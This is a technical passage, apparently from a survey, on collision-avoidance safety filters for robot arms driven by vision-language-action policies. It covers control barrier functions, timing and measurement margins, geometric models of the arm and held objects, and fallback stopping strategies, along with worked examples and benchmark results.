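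Kim gives the extreme example of an object touching a wall and moving into it at the speed of light, with a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s². The distance to the wall is zero, so this state counts as safe under the candidate, but nothing can prevent the collision. Input limits cause the problem. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) points out that if inputs are unlimited and always have some effect on ḣ, every smooth h is a CBF.

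For robot arms, the objection depends on the model. If the filter assumes the arm can change its joint velocities instantly, a command of zero always stops it. Among fixed obstacles, zero then satisfies every constraint as long as h is not negative. The missing assumption therefore holds, but so easily that the CBF adds little. Kim simulated a three-joint arm of this kind among ten obstacles, with 100 trials per setting. Neither the CBF filter nor a simple rule that only required h ≥ 0 at the next time step had any collisions. A zero collision rate in such a model is therefore weak evidence that a filter will protect a real arm, whose mass prevents it from stopping instantly.

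Kim then gave a simulated mobile robot inertia and a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s². The simple rule now led to collisions in 87 to 93 percent of trials. The CBF filter, in the two-derivative form, did well or badly depending on its gains:

| Gains α = α₂ | Collision rate, top speed 1 m/s | Top speed 3 m/s | Top speed 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 4 | 17% | 68% | 60% |
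| 5 | 50% | 82% | 74% |

These thresholds are specific to Kim's robot and obstacles, so an engineer cannot copy them to an arm. Kim also warns that zero collisions in 100 trials do not prove that a setting is valid.

AEGIS uses the simpler kind of model, in which the gripper instantly moves at 0.2 times the commanded value. Kim does not discuss AEGIS, but Kim's criticism applies to it too. AEGIS's theorem holds for a real gripper only to the extent that the low-level controller follows the corrected velocity.

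### Checking the constraint against the motors

One answer to Kim is to check whether the arm can brake as hard as the filter demands. Suppose a link approaches an obstacle at speed v and the filter starts to slow it when v = αh. To stay on the limit, the link must decelerate at αv. If it can decelerate at no more than a_max, the engineer needs

α ≤ a_max / v_max.

The forearm in the earlier braking example moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², so α can be at most 5 per second. At that value, the filter starts to slow the forearm at h = 20 cm. With α = 20 per second, the filter would do nothing until h was 5 cm, and the forearm would then go 5 cm into the margin even under full braking.

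The other option is to put the braking distance into h. For one direction of motion, with v the speed towards the obstacle,

h(q, q̇) = d(q) − d_min − v²/(2a_max).

Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026) use this construction in *On the Degree of Safety* and state that it gives a valid CBF for a mass moving between two walls. For the forearm moving at 1 m/s with 5 cm of clearance beyond the margin, the construction gives h = −5 cm, so the filter counts the state as unsafe.

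Lin and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a constraint can have no solution. The first is that the set of states includes some from which no controller can keep the system safe. Changing α doesn't help then, and the engineer has to shrink the set or install stronger motors. In their example with the two walls, doubling the gain when the program first failed made it solvable again for a while, but the mass still left the safe region. The second is that the set is fine but h or α is poorly chosen. For one simple system, they show that halving α made the constraint unsolvable, and restoring α made it solvable again. A smaller α is therefore not always safer, although it was in Kim's tests.

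This check is much harder for a seven-joint arm, because the available deceleration depends on the arm's configuration, its speed and what it is carrying. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls verifying a CBF under tight input limits "notoriously challenging". The proof also needs a controller whose output does not jump, a condition that *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) includes in its safety result. A QP's output can jump when a different obstacle becomes the limiting one.

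### Margins for delay and measurement error

The theorem assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously, whereas AEGIS does so 20 times per second. Between updates the arm keeps executing the old command while the gradient changes. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, show how to allow for this. If T is the time between updates and η is the fastest rate at which ḣ can fall during that time, the filter should require

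ḣ ≥ −αh + ½Tη, with αT ≤ 1.

At time τ into the interval, h is then at least (1 − ατ)h₀ + ½ητ(T − τ), where h₀ is its value at the last update. Neither term can be negative, so the arm is also safe between updates.

The extra term shrinks as the update rate rises. An elbow that swings on a 0.5 m radius at 2 rad/s accelerates towards the centre at 2 m/s². If η is set to this value, the extra term is 0.05 m/s at 20 updates per second. In the worked example, this reduces the permitted closing speed from 0.06 to 0.01 m/s, and the arm cannot approach at all once h falls to 2.5 cm. At 1,000 updates per second the term is only 0.001 m/s, which is a good reason to run the filter much faster than the policy. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) instead constrains the predicted value of h at the next update, also with a margin that grows with T.

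Errors in the measured state need a margin too. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, strengthen the constraint with two terms:

∇h·q̇ ≥ −αh + γ₁‖∇h‖ + γ₂‖∇h‖².

An arm may not execute its command exactly. If the error in joint velocity is at most γ₁, h stays non-negative. A larger error e can make h negative, but no lower than −(e − γ₁)²/(4γ₂α). In the worked example, setting γ₁ and γ₂ to 0.05 reduces the permitted closing speed from 0.06 to about 0.019 m/s. With these values, h stays non-negative for errors up to 0.05 rad/s, and an error of 0.1 rad/s can lower it to −6 mm. The arm would still avoid contact if d_min were 1 cm.

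An error in the measured position also leads to a wrong command, so the same terms help to a limited extent. Large values of γ₁ and γ₂ make the filter react more strongly to small changes in the measurement, which can reduce the error it tolerates. They also make the robot overly cautious. In a simulated corridor, a vehicle with the strongest setting and a small measurement error stayed near the middle instead of following its path. Nanayakkara and colleagues show that the strengthened constraint always has a solution if an ordinary CBF exists and inputs are unlimited, but real motors have limited inputs, so a solution may not exist for them.

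These margins work only for errors of limited size. If AEGIS's vision model identifies the milk carton as the obstacle when the arm is about to hit the vase, the filter has no h for the vase, and no choice of γ₁ or γ₂ will protect it.

### When no command satisfies the constraints

In the two-joint arm example with h = 0.03 m, if a person's hand moves towards the arm at 0.5 m/s, the arm has to retreat at 0.44 m/s or faster to keep ḣ from falling below −0.06 m/s. If each joint can turn at no more than 0.5 rad/s, the arm can retreat at no more than 0.2·0.5 + 0.5·0.5 = 0.35 m/s, so the QP has no solution. The theorem does not specify what the robot should do next. If the software repeats the last valid command, the arm may continue towards the hand.

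This can happen even if the model lets the arm stop instantly, because the hand can keep moving after the arm stops. In another of Kim's simulations, a robot of that kind moved among 20 moving obstacles, and a CBF filter reduced the collision rate from 19.4 to 10.8 percent over 500 episodes. Kim attributes the remaining collisions to constraints that conflict when speed is limited and to the time between updates.

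Morton and Pavone keep the program solvable by adding a slack variable t ≥ 0. The constraint becomes ḣ ≥ −αh − t, and the cost includes a large penalty on t. In the example with the hand, a large enough penalty makes the arm retreat at its full speed of 0.35 m/s, so h reaches zero after 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds if the arm stopped. Retreating is better here, provided nothing is behind the arm. Morton and Pavone say the method keeps the robot safe in most cases but does not guarantee safety. An engineer should log every step at which t is positive, because the proof does not cover those steps.

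A fallback that starts only when the program fails can also be too late. In the two-wall example, Lin and colleagues applied maximum braking as soon as the QP had no solution, and the mass still crossed the boundary. The filter has to act while the fallback can still succeed. To ensure this, *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) defines the safe set using a backup controller, such as one that brakes, which updates at the same rate as the filter. A state counts as safe only if the backup controller could take over there and keep the robot out of danger.

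## Covering the whole arm, the held object and a changing scene

A clearance constraint protects only the bodies that someone has modelled. AEGIS models the gripper and one obstacle, and fits the obstacle's ellipsoid once, at the start of an episode. So its constraint does not cover the forearm, a bottle in the gripper, a second obstacle or an obstacle that moves. To cover them, the engineer has to choose shapes for the robot and the scene. A simplified shape leaves out part of the real body or includes free space, and often does both.

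### Shapes that cover too little or too much

Spheres are popular because the distance between two of them depends only on their centres and radii. Suppose a forearm is a cylinder 30 cm long with a radius of 6 cm. To cover it with n equal spheres in a row, each sphere needs a radius of

R = √(6² + (15/n)²) cm.

A single sphere covering the forearm needs a radius of 16.2 cm and bulges 10 cm beyond the forearm's side, so the filter would forbid a lot of free space. Three spheres bulge 1.8 cm and six bulge 0.5 cm, but each sphere adds a constraint for every obstacle. Three spheres with the forearm's own radius of 6 cm don't bulge at the sides, but halfway between neighbouring centres they reach only 3.3 cm from the axis, which leaves the outer 2.7 cm of the forearm unprotected.

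Published models contain both errors. *Foam* (Coumar, Chang and colleagues, 2025) automatically converts the shapes in a URDF file into spheres. Its models of the Franka Panda have 11 to 316 spheres and tend to cover more space than the arm occupies. A hand-made model of the same arm has 59 spheres but leaves parts of the arm uncovered, so a higher count does not make a model safer. The benefit of using spheres is speed, with some distance calculations running about a hundred times faster in one software library.

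*MorphIt* (Nechyporenko, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the engineer choose how to balance full coverage against a tight fit. The software moves and resizes the spheres to reduce a weighted sum of six errors, including the volume left uncovered and the amount by which spheres stick out. A safety filter needs a high weight on uncovered volume. The engineer should still check the result, because the software minimises average errors, which can be low even when one patch is left uncovered.

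Ellipsoids fit long bodies with fewer shapes. But the smallest ellipsoid around the example forearm extends 11 cm past each end, which could block the arm from reaching close to a wall.

A fitted signed-distance field follows the real surface more closely. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Representing Robot Geometry as Distance Fields*, approximate the distance from a point p to one link as

φ(p) = Σ wᵢBᵢ(p),

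where the Bᵢ are fixed smooth functions called Bernstein polynomials. They find the weights wᵢ by least squares from points whose distance to the link they know. At run time, forward kinematics converts p into the link's own coordinates, so one fit per link works in every configuration. On a Franka arm, the average error within 3 cm of the surface was 1.7 mm, compared with 6.5 mm for a model with 55 spheres. However, the largest deviation of the fitted surface was 12.6 mm. A safety margin has to cover that worst point, which the average does not reveal.

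*Geometry-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Collision Avoidance via Bernstein Polynomial Approximations* (Jo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns such a field into a CBF by using the distance from the robot to the closest point on the obstacle's surface as h. The proof assumes convex shapes, so that the closest point moves smoothly. On a U-shaped bracket, that point can jump from one prong to the other, and the gradient of h jumps with it. Replacing the bracket with its convex hull solves this but also fills the gap between the prongs.

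An occupancy map divides the workspace into small cubes and marks each one as free or occupied. It can represent the hollow inside a bowl, and it needs neither fitted obstacle shapes nor a detector that recognises the bowl. Its errors come from the size of the cubes and from surfaces hidden from the sensors.

### Predicting how the forearm moves

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extends AEGIS along the arm with five ellipsoids. Three overlapping ellipsoids cover the forearm and the other two cover the wrist and gripper, leaving the elbow and upper arm uncovered. Each ellipsoid adds one constraint to the same quadratic program, which takes about 2 milliseconds to solve on a laptop processor.

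The policy commands only the gripper, so the filter predicts each ellipsoid's velocity from the gripper velocity u in the way shown earlier for the elbow, with J⁺u as the joint velocity. This is the smallest joint velocity that produces u, but a seven-joint arm can produce the same gripper motion in other ways:

q̇ = J⁺u + (I − J⁺J) z,

where J is the gripper's Jacobian and z can be any joint velocity. The second term moves the arm without moving the gripper. The controller below the filter determines this motion, for example by pulling the arm towards a preferred posture, and the filter's prediction leaves it out.

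The arm from the first section can swing its elbow on a circle of 26 cm radius while the wrist stays still. The middle of its forearm is 13 cm from the axis of that swing. If the controller swings the elbow at 0.2 rad/s while the policy holds the gripper still, the middle of the forearm moves at 2.6 cm/s. The filter predicts a speed of zero because u is zero, so it passes the command. The forearm then crosses a 1 cm gap in about 0.4 seconds. Agarwal and Raghunathan acknowledge that the prediction only approximates the motion of the links. Unlike OSCBF, a filter that changes only u cannot swing the elbow out of the way, so it has to move the gripper to protect the forearm.

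The filter follows a moving obstacle by tracking its pixels. It first identifies the obstacle and fits an ellipsoid to it as AEGIS does. It then uses optical flow, which matches small image patches between frames, to measure how far the obstacle has moved in the image. Every five control steps, it shifts the ellipsoid's centre by the corresponding distance. It keeps the ellipsoid's original shape and orientation and assumes that the obstacle stays at the same height. If someone lifts the obstacle by 10 cm and the camera looks down at 45 degrees, the filter will place it 10 cm too far from the camera.

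Agarwal and Raghunathan tested the filter with π0.5 in simulation under six conditions, with 624 episodes each. The hazard stood still, circled, moved back and forth, or moved away by 50, 150 or 300 mm. Whenever it moved, it moved at 50 mm/s. An episode counted as a collision if something displaced the hazard by more than 1 mm from its scripted position.

| System | Collision rate | Task success | Safe success |
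|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 65.62% | 62.93% | 29.35% |
| OSCBF | 48.96% | 65.17% | 41.88% |
| AEGIS | 35.74% | 62.55% | 44.90% |
| Multi-Link | 27.27% | 61.38% | 50.43% |

This definition includes disturbances without direct contact. The share of episodes in which the robot touched the hazard fell from 53.85 percent for π0.5 alone to 13.17 percent with the filter.

Multi-Link covers more of the arm than AEGIS and, unlike AEGIS, tracks the hazard, so the table does not isolate the benefit of the extra coverage. Agarwal and Raghunathan tested this separately by comparing gripper-only and five-ellipsoid coverage on SafeLIBERO's fixed obstacles, with the same perception and controller. The collision rate fell from 31.31 percent with gripper-only coverage to 25.19 percent with five ellipsoids. Safe success rose from 51.56 to 52.88 percent, which was not statistically significant.

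The comparison with OSCBF is weaker evidence because the systems use different models of the robot. OSCBF's spheres end short of the open fingertips, while the gripper ellipsoids in AEGIS and Multi-Link enclose the fingers with a margin. Agarwal and Raghunathan also left OSCBF's gains untuned. When they enclosed the hazard in a sphere instead of the tighter ellipsoid, OSCBF's collision rate in the 300 mm condition fell from 31.73 to 25.80 percent, which was not significantly different from Multi-Link's 22.44 percent. So the results do not show that Morton and Pavone's approach of filtering torques protects less than filtering gripper commands.

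In tests on a physical SO-101 arm, a person carried the hazard across the arm's path. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it, and completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it. The number of episodes is small, and a person cannot repeat the same hand movement exactly. When the quadratic program has no solution, this version of the filter executes the policy's original command, so an engineer would need to add a fallback before relying on it.

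### From sample points to the whole surface

Filters that use an occupancy map usually represent the robot by points on its surface, so a thin post could pass between two points without violating any constraint. Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* by choosing the points so that every part of the surface is less than a distance ε from one of them, and by enlarging every obstacle by ε. A point outside the enlarged obstacles is at least ε from the real ones, so the surface less than ε from that point cannot touch them.

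Enlarging the obstacles by ε reduces the free space available to the arm. On a Franka FR3, ε = 10 cm needed 30 points and ε = 5 cm needed 121. A forearm 12 cm thick can need a gap of 12 + 2·10 = 32 cm to pass between two boxes with 30 points, and 22 cm with 121. When ε was 20 cm or more, the enlarged obstacles took up so much of the workspace that the quadratic program sometimes had no solution.

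The map also has to become a function h with a usable gradient. The distance to the nearest obstacle is unsuitable where two obstacles are equally near, because its gradient jumps there. Wilkinson and colleagues instead solve Poisson's equation in the free space,

∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f,

with f negative and h = 0 on the surfaces of the enlarged obstacles. The solution is positive and smooth everywhere in between.

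A corridor of width L between two walls shows the difference. With f = −2/L, the solution at distance x from one wall is h = x(L − x)/L. In a 40 cm corridor, h is almost equal to the distance close to a wall, but it levels off to 10 cm in the middle, where the true distance is 20 cm. The gradient of the distance jumps from +1 to −1 in the middle, while the gradient of h passes smoothly through zero. An engineer therefore cannot read a clearance in centimetres from h.

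A single such function covers all the obstacles, and the filter evaluates it at every sample point. The team tested the filter on the FR3 while a second arm, carrying a ball, moved into its workspace, and the FR3 avoided it. They note that the obstacle must move slowly enough for the arm and the update rate to keep up, and that the robot's base cannot move out of an obstacle's way.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a VLA. Its filter outputs joint velocities, so it does not need to predict how a gripper command will move the forearm, although the low-level controller still has to follow those velocities. The main difficulty is computing time. One update takes 262 milliseconds with 1 cm cubes throughout a workspace 2.4 m wide. VLPSA reduces this to 8.5 milliseconds by using 3 cm cubes for the whole workspace and 1 cm cubes only for the region of the task.

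The software marks a whole coarse cube as occupied if any part of it is, so near an obstacle the coarse grid blocks off space that the fine grid correctly shows as free. The fine grid is also wrong at the edge of its region, where its h falls to zero even if nothing is there. VLPSA avoids both errors by taking the larger of the two h values at each sample point.

A real arm appears in its own depth measurements, so without a correction, the filter would treat the forearm as an obstacle and try to move it away from itself. VLPSA deletes measurements close to the arm's sample points. This also deletes measurements of any obstacle already that close when the robot starts.

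For the hardware tests, the team fine-tuned π0.5 on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana into a bowl, none of which contained obstacles. The map came from two stereo cameras and two LiDARs, which measure distance with laser light. On a cluttered table, π0.5 alone completed the task but hit several objects, and with VLPSA it completed the task without touching any. In another run, the robot placed the banana twice while a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. These runs show that the whole pipeline works in real time on a physical arm, but no trial counts are given, so its failure rate is unknown.

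### Adding the object in the gripper

Once the robot picks up a bottle, the bottle can hit things too. The filter in *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) therefore switches between two sets of protected bodies. Before a grasp, the set contains the arm's links, including the fingers. Once the gripper has been closed near the target object for several control steps, the filter adds the object, whose shape it has already reconstructed from camera images and depth. Objects often shift as the fingers tighten, so the filter keeps correcting the object's position for a short time after the grasp, then treats it as fixed to the hand.

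WBAG uses fitted signed-distance fields for all the bodies. It combines the clearances h_b between one obstacle and every protected body b into a single number with a soft minimum:

H = −(1/β) ln Σ exp(−βh_b).

H changes smoothly when a different link becomes the closest, whereas the ordinary minimum would switch abruptly. H is also never larger than the smallest clearance, so keeping H non-negative keeps every h_b non-negative.

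With WBAG's value of β = 100 per metre, 1/β is 1 cm. If one link is 3 cm from the obstacle and another is 10 cm away, H is almost exactly 3 cm. If the second link is 4 cm away instead, H is 2.7 cm, and the filter's gradient weights the closer link 73 percent and the other 27 percent. If both are 3 cm away, H is 2.3 cm. The filter is therefore more cautious when several bodies are close to the obstacle. For n bodies at the same distance, H is ln n cm less than that distance, or 1.6 cm less for five bodies. WBAG also sums over several nearby points on the obstacle, which reduces H further.

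Zhen and colleagues prove that the arm stays safe before and after a grasp, but not during the switch. Suppose a milk carton stands 0.5 cm from a bowl and the arm is 4 cm from the bowl. WBAG adds a 1 cm margin around obstacles, so the smallest clearance before the grasp is 3 cm. When the fingers close and the carton joins the protected set, the smallest clearance drops to −0.5 cm, although nothing has moved. The constraint then pushes the carton away from the bowl, but the proof applies only if the enlarged set was clear of obstacles at the moment of the grasp. An engineer could compute the clearance with the object included before letting the gripper close. VLPSA's proof has the same gap, because it assumes that the held object starts clear of everything, while a real object starts on a table.

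Tests of WBAG on SafeLIBERO show how much each part of the geometry contributes. Zhen and colleagues ran 1,600 episodes per version with π0.5 and counted an episode as safe if no object irrelevant to the task moved more than 1 cm. All the filters in this table treat every such object they detect as an obstacle.

| Protected bodies | Episodes without a disturbance | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| None (π0.5 alone) | 21.25% | 19.00% |
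| Gripper, as a hand-made ellipsoid | 82.75% | 46.25% |
| Gripper and held object, as fitted shapes | 68.40% | 46.96% |
| Whole arm | 77.50% | 46.31% |
| Whole arm and held object | 97.38% | 59.38% |

Leaving out the held object lowers the share of episodes without a disturbance by about 20 percentage points, and leaving out the rest of the arm lowers it by 29. The hand-made ellipsoid does better than fitted shapes for the gripper and the object, probably because the tighter shapes remove an unplanned margin. The ellipsoid is larger than the gripper, and the researchers lengthen it for milk, orange juice and soup, so it happens to cover some of the held object and the wrist.

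More coverage did not help on every set of tasks. On SafeLIBERO's Goal tasks, WBAG's safe success was 58.00 percent, compared with 76.75 percent for a simpler filter that modeled the gripper as an ellipsoid and considered only one obstacle. Zhen and colleagues tested WBAG only in simulation, and the simulator identified the target, its destination and the objects supporting them. WBAG can also relax its constraints when they conflict, so the proof does not fully apply to the software they tested.

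VLPSA covers the held object by adding sample points on a box around it. This raised the share of SafeLIBERO episodes without a collision from 76.7 to 91.2 percent and safe success from 38.0 to 52.1 percent. π0.5 alone avoided collisions in 23.1 percent of episodes, and AEGIS did so in 73.0 percent. But AEGIS had about the same safe success as VLPSA, at 54.4 percent, because VLPSA prevented more collisions but also stopped more tasks from finishing. Some tasks failed when the arm was holding an object and needed a longer detour than the policy could plan.

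Wilkinson and colleagues examined why collisions remained even though the filter covered the whole arm. Some obstacles were never visible to the cameras, and some held objects slipped far in the gripper, so their sample points were in the wrong place. The simulator also uses simplified shapes to calculate contacts, and these can extend past the visible objects. Hitting the invisible part of a shape could push the arm off its commanded motion and into a real collision.

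### Exempting the object the robot must touch

A filter that kept the gripper away from everything would prevent every grasp. AEGIS avoids this by guarding against a single obstacle. A filter that guards against the whole scene needs a list of exceptions, and a mistake in the list either blocks the task or permits a collision. On hardware, VLPSA detects the pick-up and placement targets named in the task description and clears their bounding boxes from the map. The filter then no longer protects anything else inside those boxes.

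*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets the exception from the policy itself. Its filter, KNOWS, uses the attention weights of π0.5, which determine how strongly each part of the camera image influences the action. The network computes many sets of these weights, one for each attention head. Park and colleagues recorded every set in four episodes and chose the head that concentrated most on the object the robot was approaching.

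At every control step, KNOWS adds up that head's attention on each object over the last few frames and divides by the object's area in the image. Without the division, KNOWS would exempt large objects too often. For example, a cereal box that covers 40 image patches and receives 30 percent of the attention gets 0.75 percent per patch. A mug that covers 8 patches and receives 20 percent gets 2.5 percent per patch, so KNOWS exempts the mug. If no object scores clearly higher than the rest, KNOWS exempts nothing, which can delay a grasp but keeps the filter active for every object. Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds. The filter also tracks every object and updates its position at each step.

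Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared KNOWS with a filter that received the obstacle's true starting position and never updated it. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the collision rate was 70.8 percent with the fixed filter and 26.9 percent with KNOWS. With static obstacles, KNOWS did somewhat worse than the fixed filter, with a collision rate of 27.4 percent compared with 20.8 percent. Because only KNOWS tracked the obstacles, its large improvement with moving obstacles does not show that attention is a good way to find the target. Testing a filter with tracking and a fixed, correct target would separate the two effects.

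Taking the exception from the policy also makes the filter less independent. If the policy reaches for the wrong object and attends to it, KNOWS will exempt that object. In 80 long episodes, Park and colleagues found that early attention on the correct target was usually higher in successes than in failures, so the signal tends to be weaker when the policy is doing badly. VLPSA takes its target from outside the policy. In some of its failures, the policy kept trying to pick up an object that the filter was protecting, and the object stayed safe. An independent target is the better choice where a wrong grasp could cause damage.

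KNOWS models only the gripper, and Park and colleagues report that the elbow and upper arm occasionally collide. If its optimization problem has no solution, KNOWS commands the gripper to stop.

### When the obstacle is not where the filter places it

All of these filters calculate clearances from an estimated position. To measure the effect of errors in that estimate, Agarwal and Raghunathan shifted the hazard's ellipsoid from its fitted position on the static benchmark. The filter kept 92.0 percent of its reduction in collisions with a 25 mm shift and 72.6 percent with a 50 mm shift. When they left the ellipsoid in place and moved the hazard instead, the filter kept 82.1 percent of the reduction at 25 mm but only 27.6 percent at 50 mm. The median error of the initial fit was 20.8 mm, so the fit is usually good enough for an obstacle that stays still, but the filter has to track one that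 moves.

When the hazard moved away by 300 mm, the collision rate was 30.29 percent with a fixed ellipsoid, 22.44 percent with optical flow, and 18.43 percent with the hazard's exact shape and motion. Better perception could therefore remove less than a fifth of the collisions that remained with optical flow. The rest must have other causes, such as the unprotected elbow or the approximate prediction of the forearm's motion.

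Re-detecting the hazard at regular intervals did not help. To avoid switching to a different object, the software rejected any new position more than 50 mm from the last one, and it accepted at least one update in only 184 of 624 episodes. With a stationary hazard, repeatedly refitting the ellipsoid raised the collision rate by 8.8 percentage points, because its shape varied from one fit to the next.

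A wrong name is harder to notice than a wrong position. In 6 of the 624 episodes, the vision-language model gave the same plausible but wrong name, and the filter guarded a different object. The overall collision rate was 22.44 percent with either the model's names or corrected ones, so it did not reveal the problem. The error would matter a great deal in a workplace where the misnamed object was always present. An engineer should therefore check the name the model gives to each object the robot will meet, as well as the overall collision rate.

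The arm often blocks the camera's view of an obstacle. KNOWS then keeps using the obstacle's last known position. If the obstacle moves at 50 mm/s behind the arm for two seconds, it will be 10 cm from where the filter places it. VLPSA reduces the problem by using several sensors, since one may detect what the arm hides from another, but it cannot protect an object that none of them has detected.

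Even with a perfect tracker, the filter's estimate of a moving hazard's position is out of date between updates. Multi-Link runs at 20 steps per second and updates the position every five steps, or 0.25 seconds. At 50 mm/s, the hazard moves 12.5 mm in that time, and the filter's constraint has no term for its velocity. The engineer can enlarge the ellipsoid by the greatest distance the hazard can travel between updates, here 12.5 mm, and by more if processing adds a delay.

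Updating at every step would reduce this distance to 2.5 mm, but doing so did not reduce collisions in Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests. Optical flow misplaced the hazard by about 48 mm at either rate, so the distance travelled between updates hardly mattered. It matters for faster obstacles, because a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 25 cm in 0.25 seconds, and a margin that large would leave the arm little room to work. VLPSA's hardware version updates its safety function 40 times per second, so the same hand would travel 2.5 cm between updates, not counting processing time.

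## Verifying a motion before execution and keeping a fallback ready

A CBF filter corrects each command as it arrives, and by then there may be no safe command left. In the example with the two walls, even maximum braking came too late. Other filters plan the stop before the arm moves. They allow a motion only if the arm can make it without a collision and can still stop safely afterwards.

### Always keeping a way to stop

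Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, use a simple form of this rule. At every step, their filter predicts the state the nominal command would lead to. From that state, it searches for a safe continuation, a sequence of further commands that stops the robot without a collision. If it finds one, it passes the nominal command and stores the continuation. Otherwise, it executes the continuation it stored earlier.

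The proof is by induction. Suppose the robot has a safe continuation stored now. If the filter passes the next command, it has found a new safe continuation. If it rejects the command, the robot takes the first step of the stored one, and the remaining steps, followed by standing still, form a safe continuation. So the robot always has a safe continuation, as long as the model predicts its motion correctly and nothing moves into its path. The continuation has to be long enough for a full stop. The forearm that moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 0.2 seconds, or four steps at 20 steps per second.

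A failed search doesn't endanger the robot, but it can cause an unnecessary intervention, so the filter tests many random command sequences. Park, Sung and Ahn prove that if none of 757 sampled sequences is safe, then almost certainly at most 10 percent of the sequences the filter could have drawn are safe. This "probabilistic guarantee" limits unnecessary interventions, not the chance of a collision. In 100 simulated test cases at a road junction with five cars, the filter prevented the collisions that occurred in 15 cases without it, but it intervened in 38.

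For an arm, the check has to cover every link, including its motion between two steps. Precomputing the safe states with a Hamilton–Jacobi value function would avoid the search, but the computation required grows steeply with the number of joints.

### Checking the space that the arm sweeps through

*RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) applies the rule to action chunks. The policy proposes 32 steps at a time, and the arm executes the first 8 or 16 before switching to the next chunk. While the arm executes these steps, RAIL predicts the state it will end in, gets the policy's next chunk for that state, and checks two things. The steps to be executed from the new chunk must keep the arm clear of all obstacles, and a conventional motion planner must find a safe stopping motion from the end of those steps. If either check fails, the arm follows the stopping motion that RAIL stored with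 the previous chunk. The policy can try again once the arm has stopped.

The first check uses reachability analysis, which calculates a set that contains every state the robot could reach. RAIL divides the motion into short intervals of length δ. During one interval, a joint can move away from its starting angle by at most

δ|q̇| + ½ δ² q̈_max,

where q̈_max is the joint's greatest acceleration. From these ranges, RAIL computes a volume that contains each link at every possible combination of joint angles, and tests whether it overlaps an obstacle.

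The volume is larger than the space the link passes through, because RAIL encloses each circular arc in a rectangle. If a 50 cm link turns through 1 radian in one interval, the rectangle is 6.1 cm thick. With ten intervals of 0.1 radians, each rectangle is only 0.6 mm thick, so short intervals leave the arm much more free space.

Jung and colleagues take the acceleration limit q̈_max from the demonstrations and add a small margin. This value could be too low for a new arm, or for a policy that moves more abruptly than the demonstrators did, and the volume would miss part of the motion. A limit taken from the motors or the controller would be better.

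The team tested RAIL on a simulated arm that had to pick a can out of clutter and place it in a bin. They used two policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy. Diffusion Policy is a network that generates chunks of actions by refining random numbers.

| Policy | Task success | Safe success | Time steps in collision | Average episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 78% | 58% | 27.2% | 723 steps |
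| Diffusion Policy with RAIL | 68% | 68% | 0% | 1,385 steps |
| ACT | 74% | 62% | 35.4% | 1,435 steps |
| ACT with RAIL | 58% | 58% | 0% | 1,294 steps |

The unfiltered policies often succeeded by pushing the clutter aside. RAIL prevented this and raised Diffusion Policy's safe success rate by 10 percentage points, but lowered ACT's by 4. It also nearly doubled the length of Diffusion Policy episodes. In one episode, the policy repeatedly generated unsafe motions in a tight gap until one happened to pass RAIL's safety check.

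RAIL worked better when it approved fewer steps at a time. Jung and colleagues compared eight versions of each policy. With Diffusion Policy, RAIL raised safe success by an average of 9.25 percentage points when the arm executed 8 steps at a time, and by 2.25 points with 16 steps. With ACT, it raised safe success by 2 points with 8 steps but lowered it by 7.2 points with 16. This is probably because RAIL rejects all the steps if any of them leads to a collision, and a longer motion has more steps that could.

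RAIL is hard to combine with a VLA because it needs the policy's next chunk before the arm has finished the current one, so software must predict the policy's input. In the test, that input was the positions of the arm and the objects, which are predictable when the obstacles stand still. A VLA needs camera images, which are much harder to predict. Jung and colleagues list this and the longer episodes as RAIL's two main limitations.

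They also ran RAIL on a physical Franka Panda that had to carry an object past wine glasses and stacked blocks. The arm completed the task safely, though they give no trial counts. Each plan took 0.42 seconds, but 8 steps last only 0.4 seconds at 20 steps per second, so the arm would have to execute more steps per chunk or sometimes fall back on its stopping motion.

### Braking along the policy's own path

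RAIL's stopping motion can take the arm off the path that the policy chose. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, argue that leaving the path is itself a problem, because the policy may not be able to continue from a position that its training data did not contain. Their filter, PACS, changes only the arm's speed, so the arm brakes along the policy's path and resumes from there when the way is clear.

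PACS first turns the action chunk into a list of joint configurations and computes the fastest trajectory through them that respects the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. This takes about 5 milliseconds. Then, up to 1,000 times per second, it checks a short piece of this trajectory followed by a full stop on the same path. It calculates the space the arm could occupy during this motion and the space a person or moving object could reach in the same time. If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm executes the short piece. Otherwise, it follows the last stopping motion that passed the check.

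Suppose a gripper moves towards a hand at 0.5 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². It stops after 0.1 seconds and 2.5 cm. If the hand can move at up to 1 m/s, it may come 10 cm closer in that time, and the sensor's reading of its position may be off by 1 cm. The filter therefore needs a gap of 13.5 cm. At 0.1 m/s, the gripper stops after 0.02 seconds and 1 mm, so a gap of 3.1 cm is enough and the arm can work much closer to a person.

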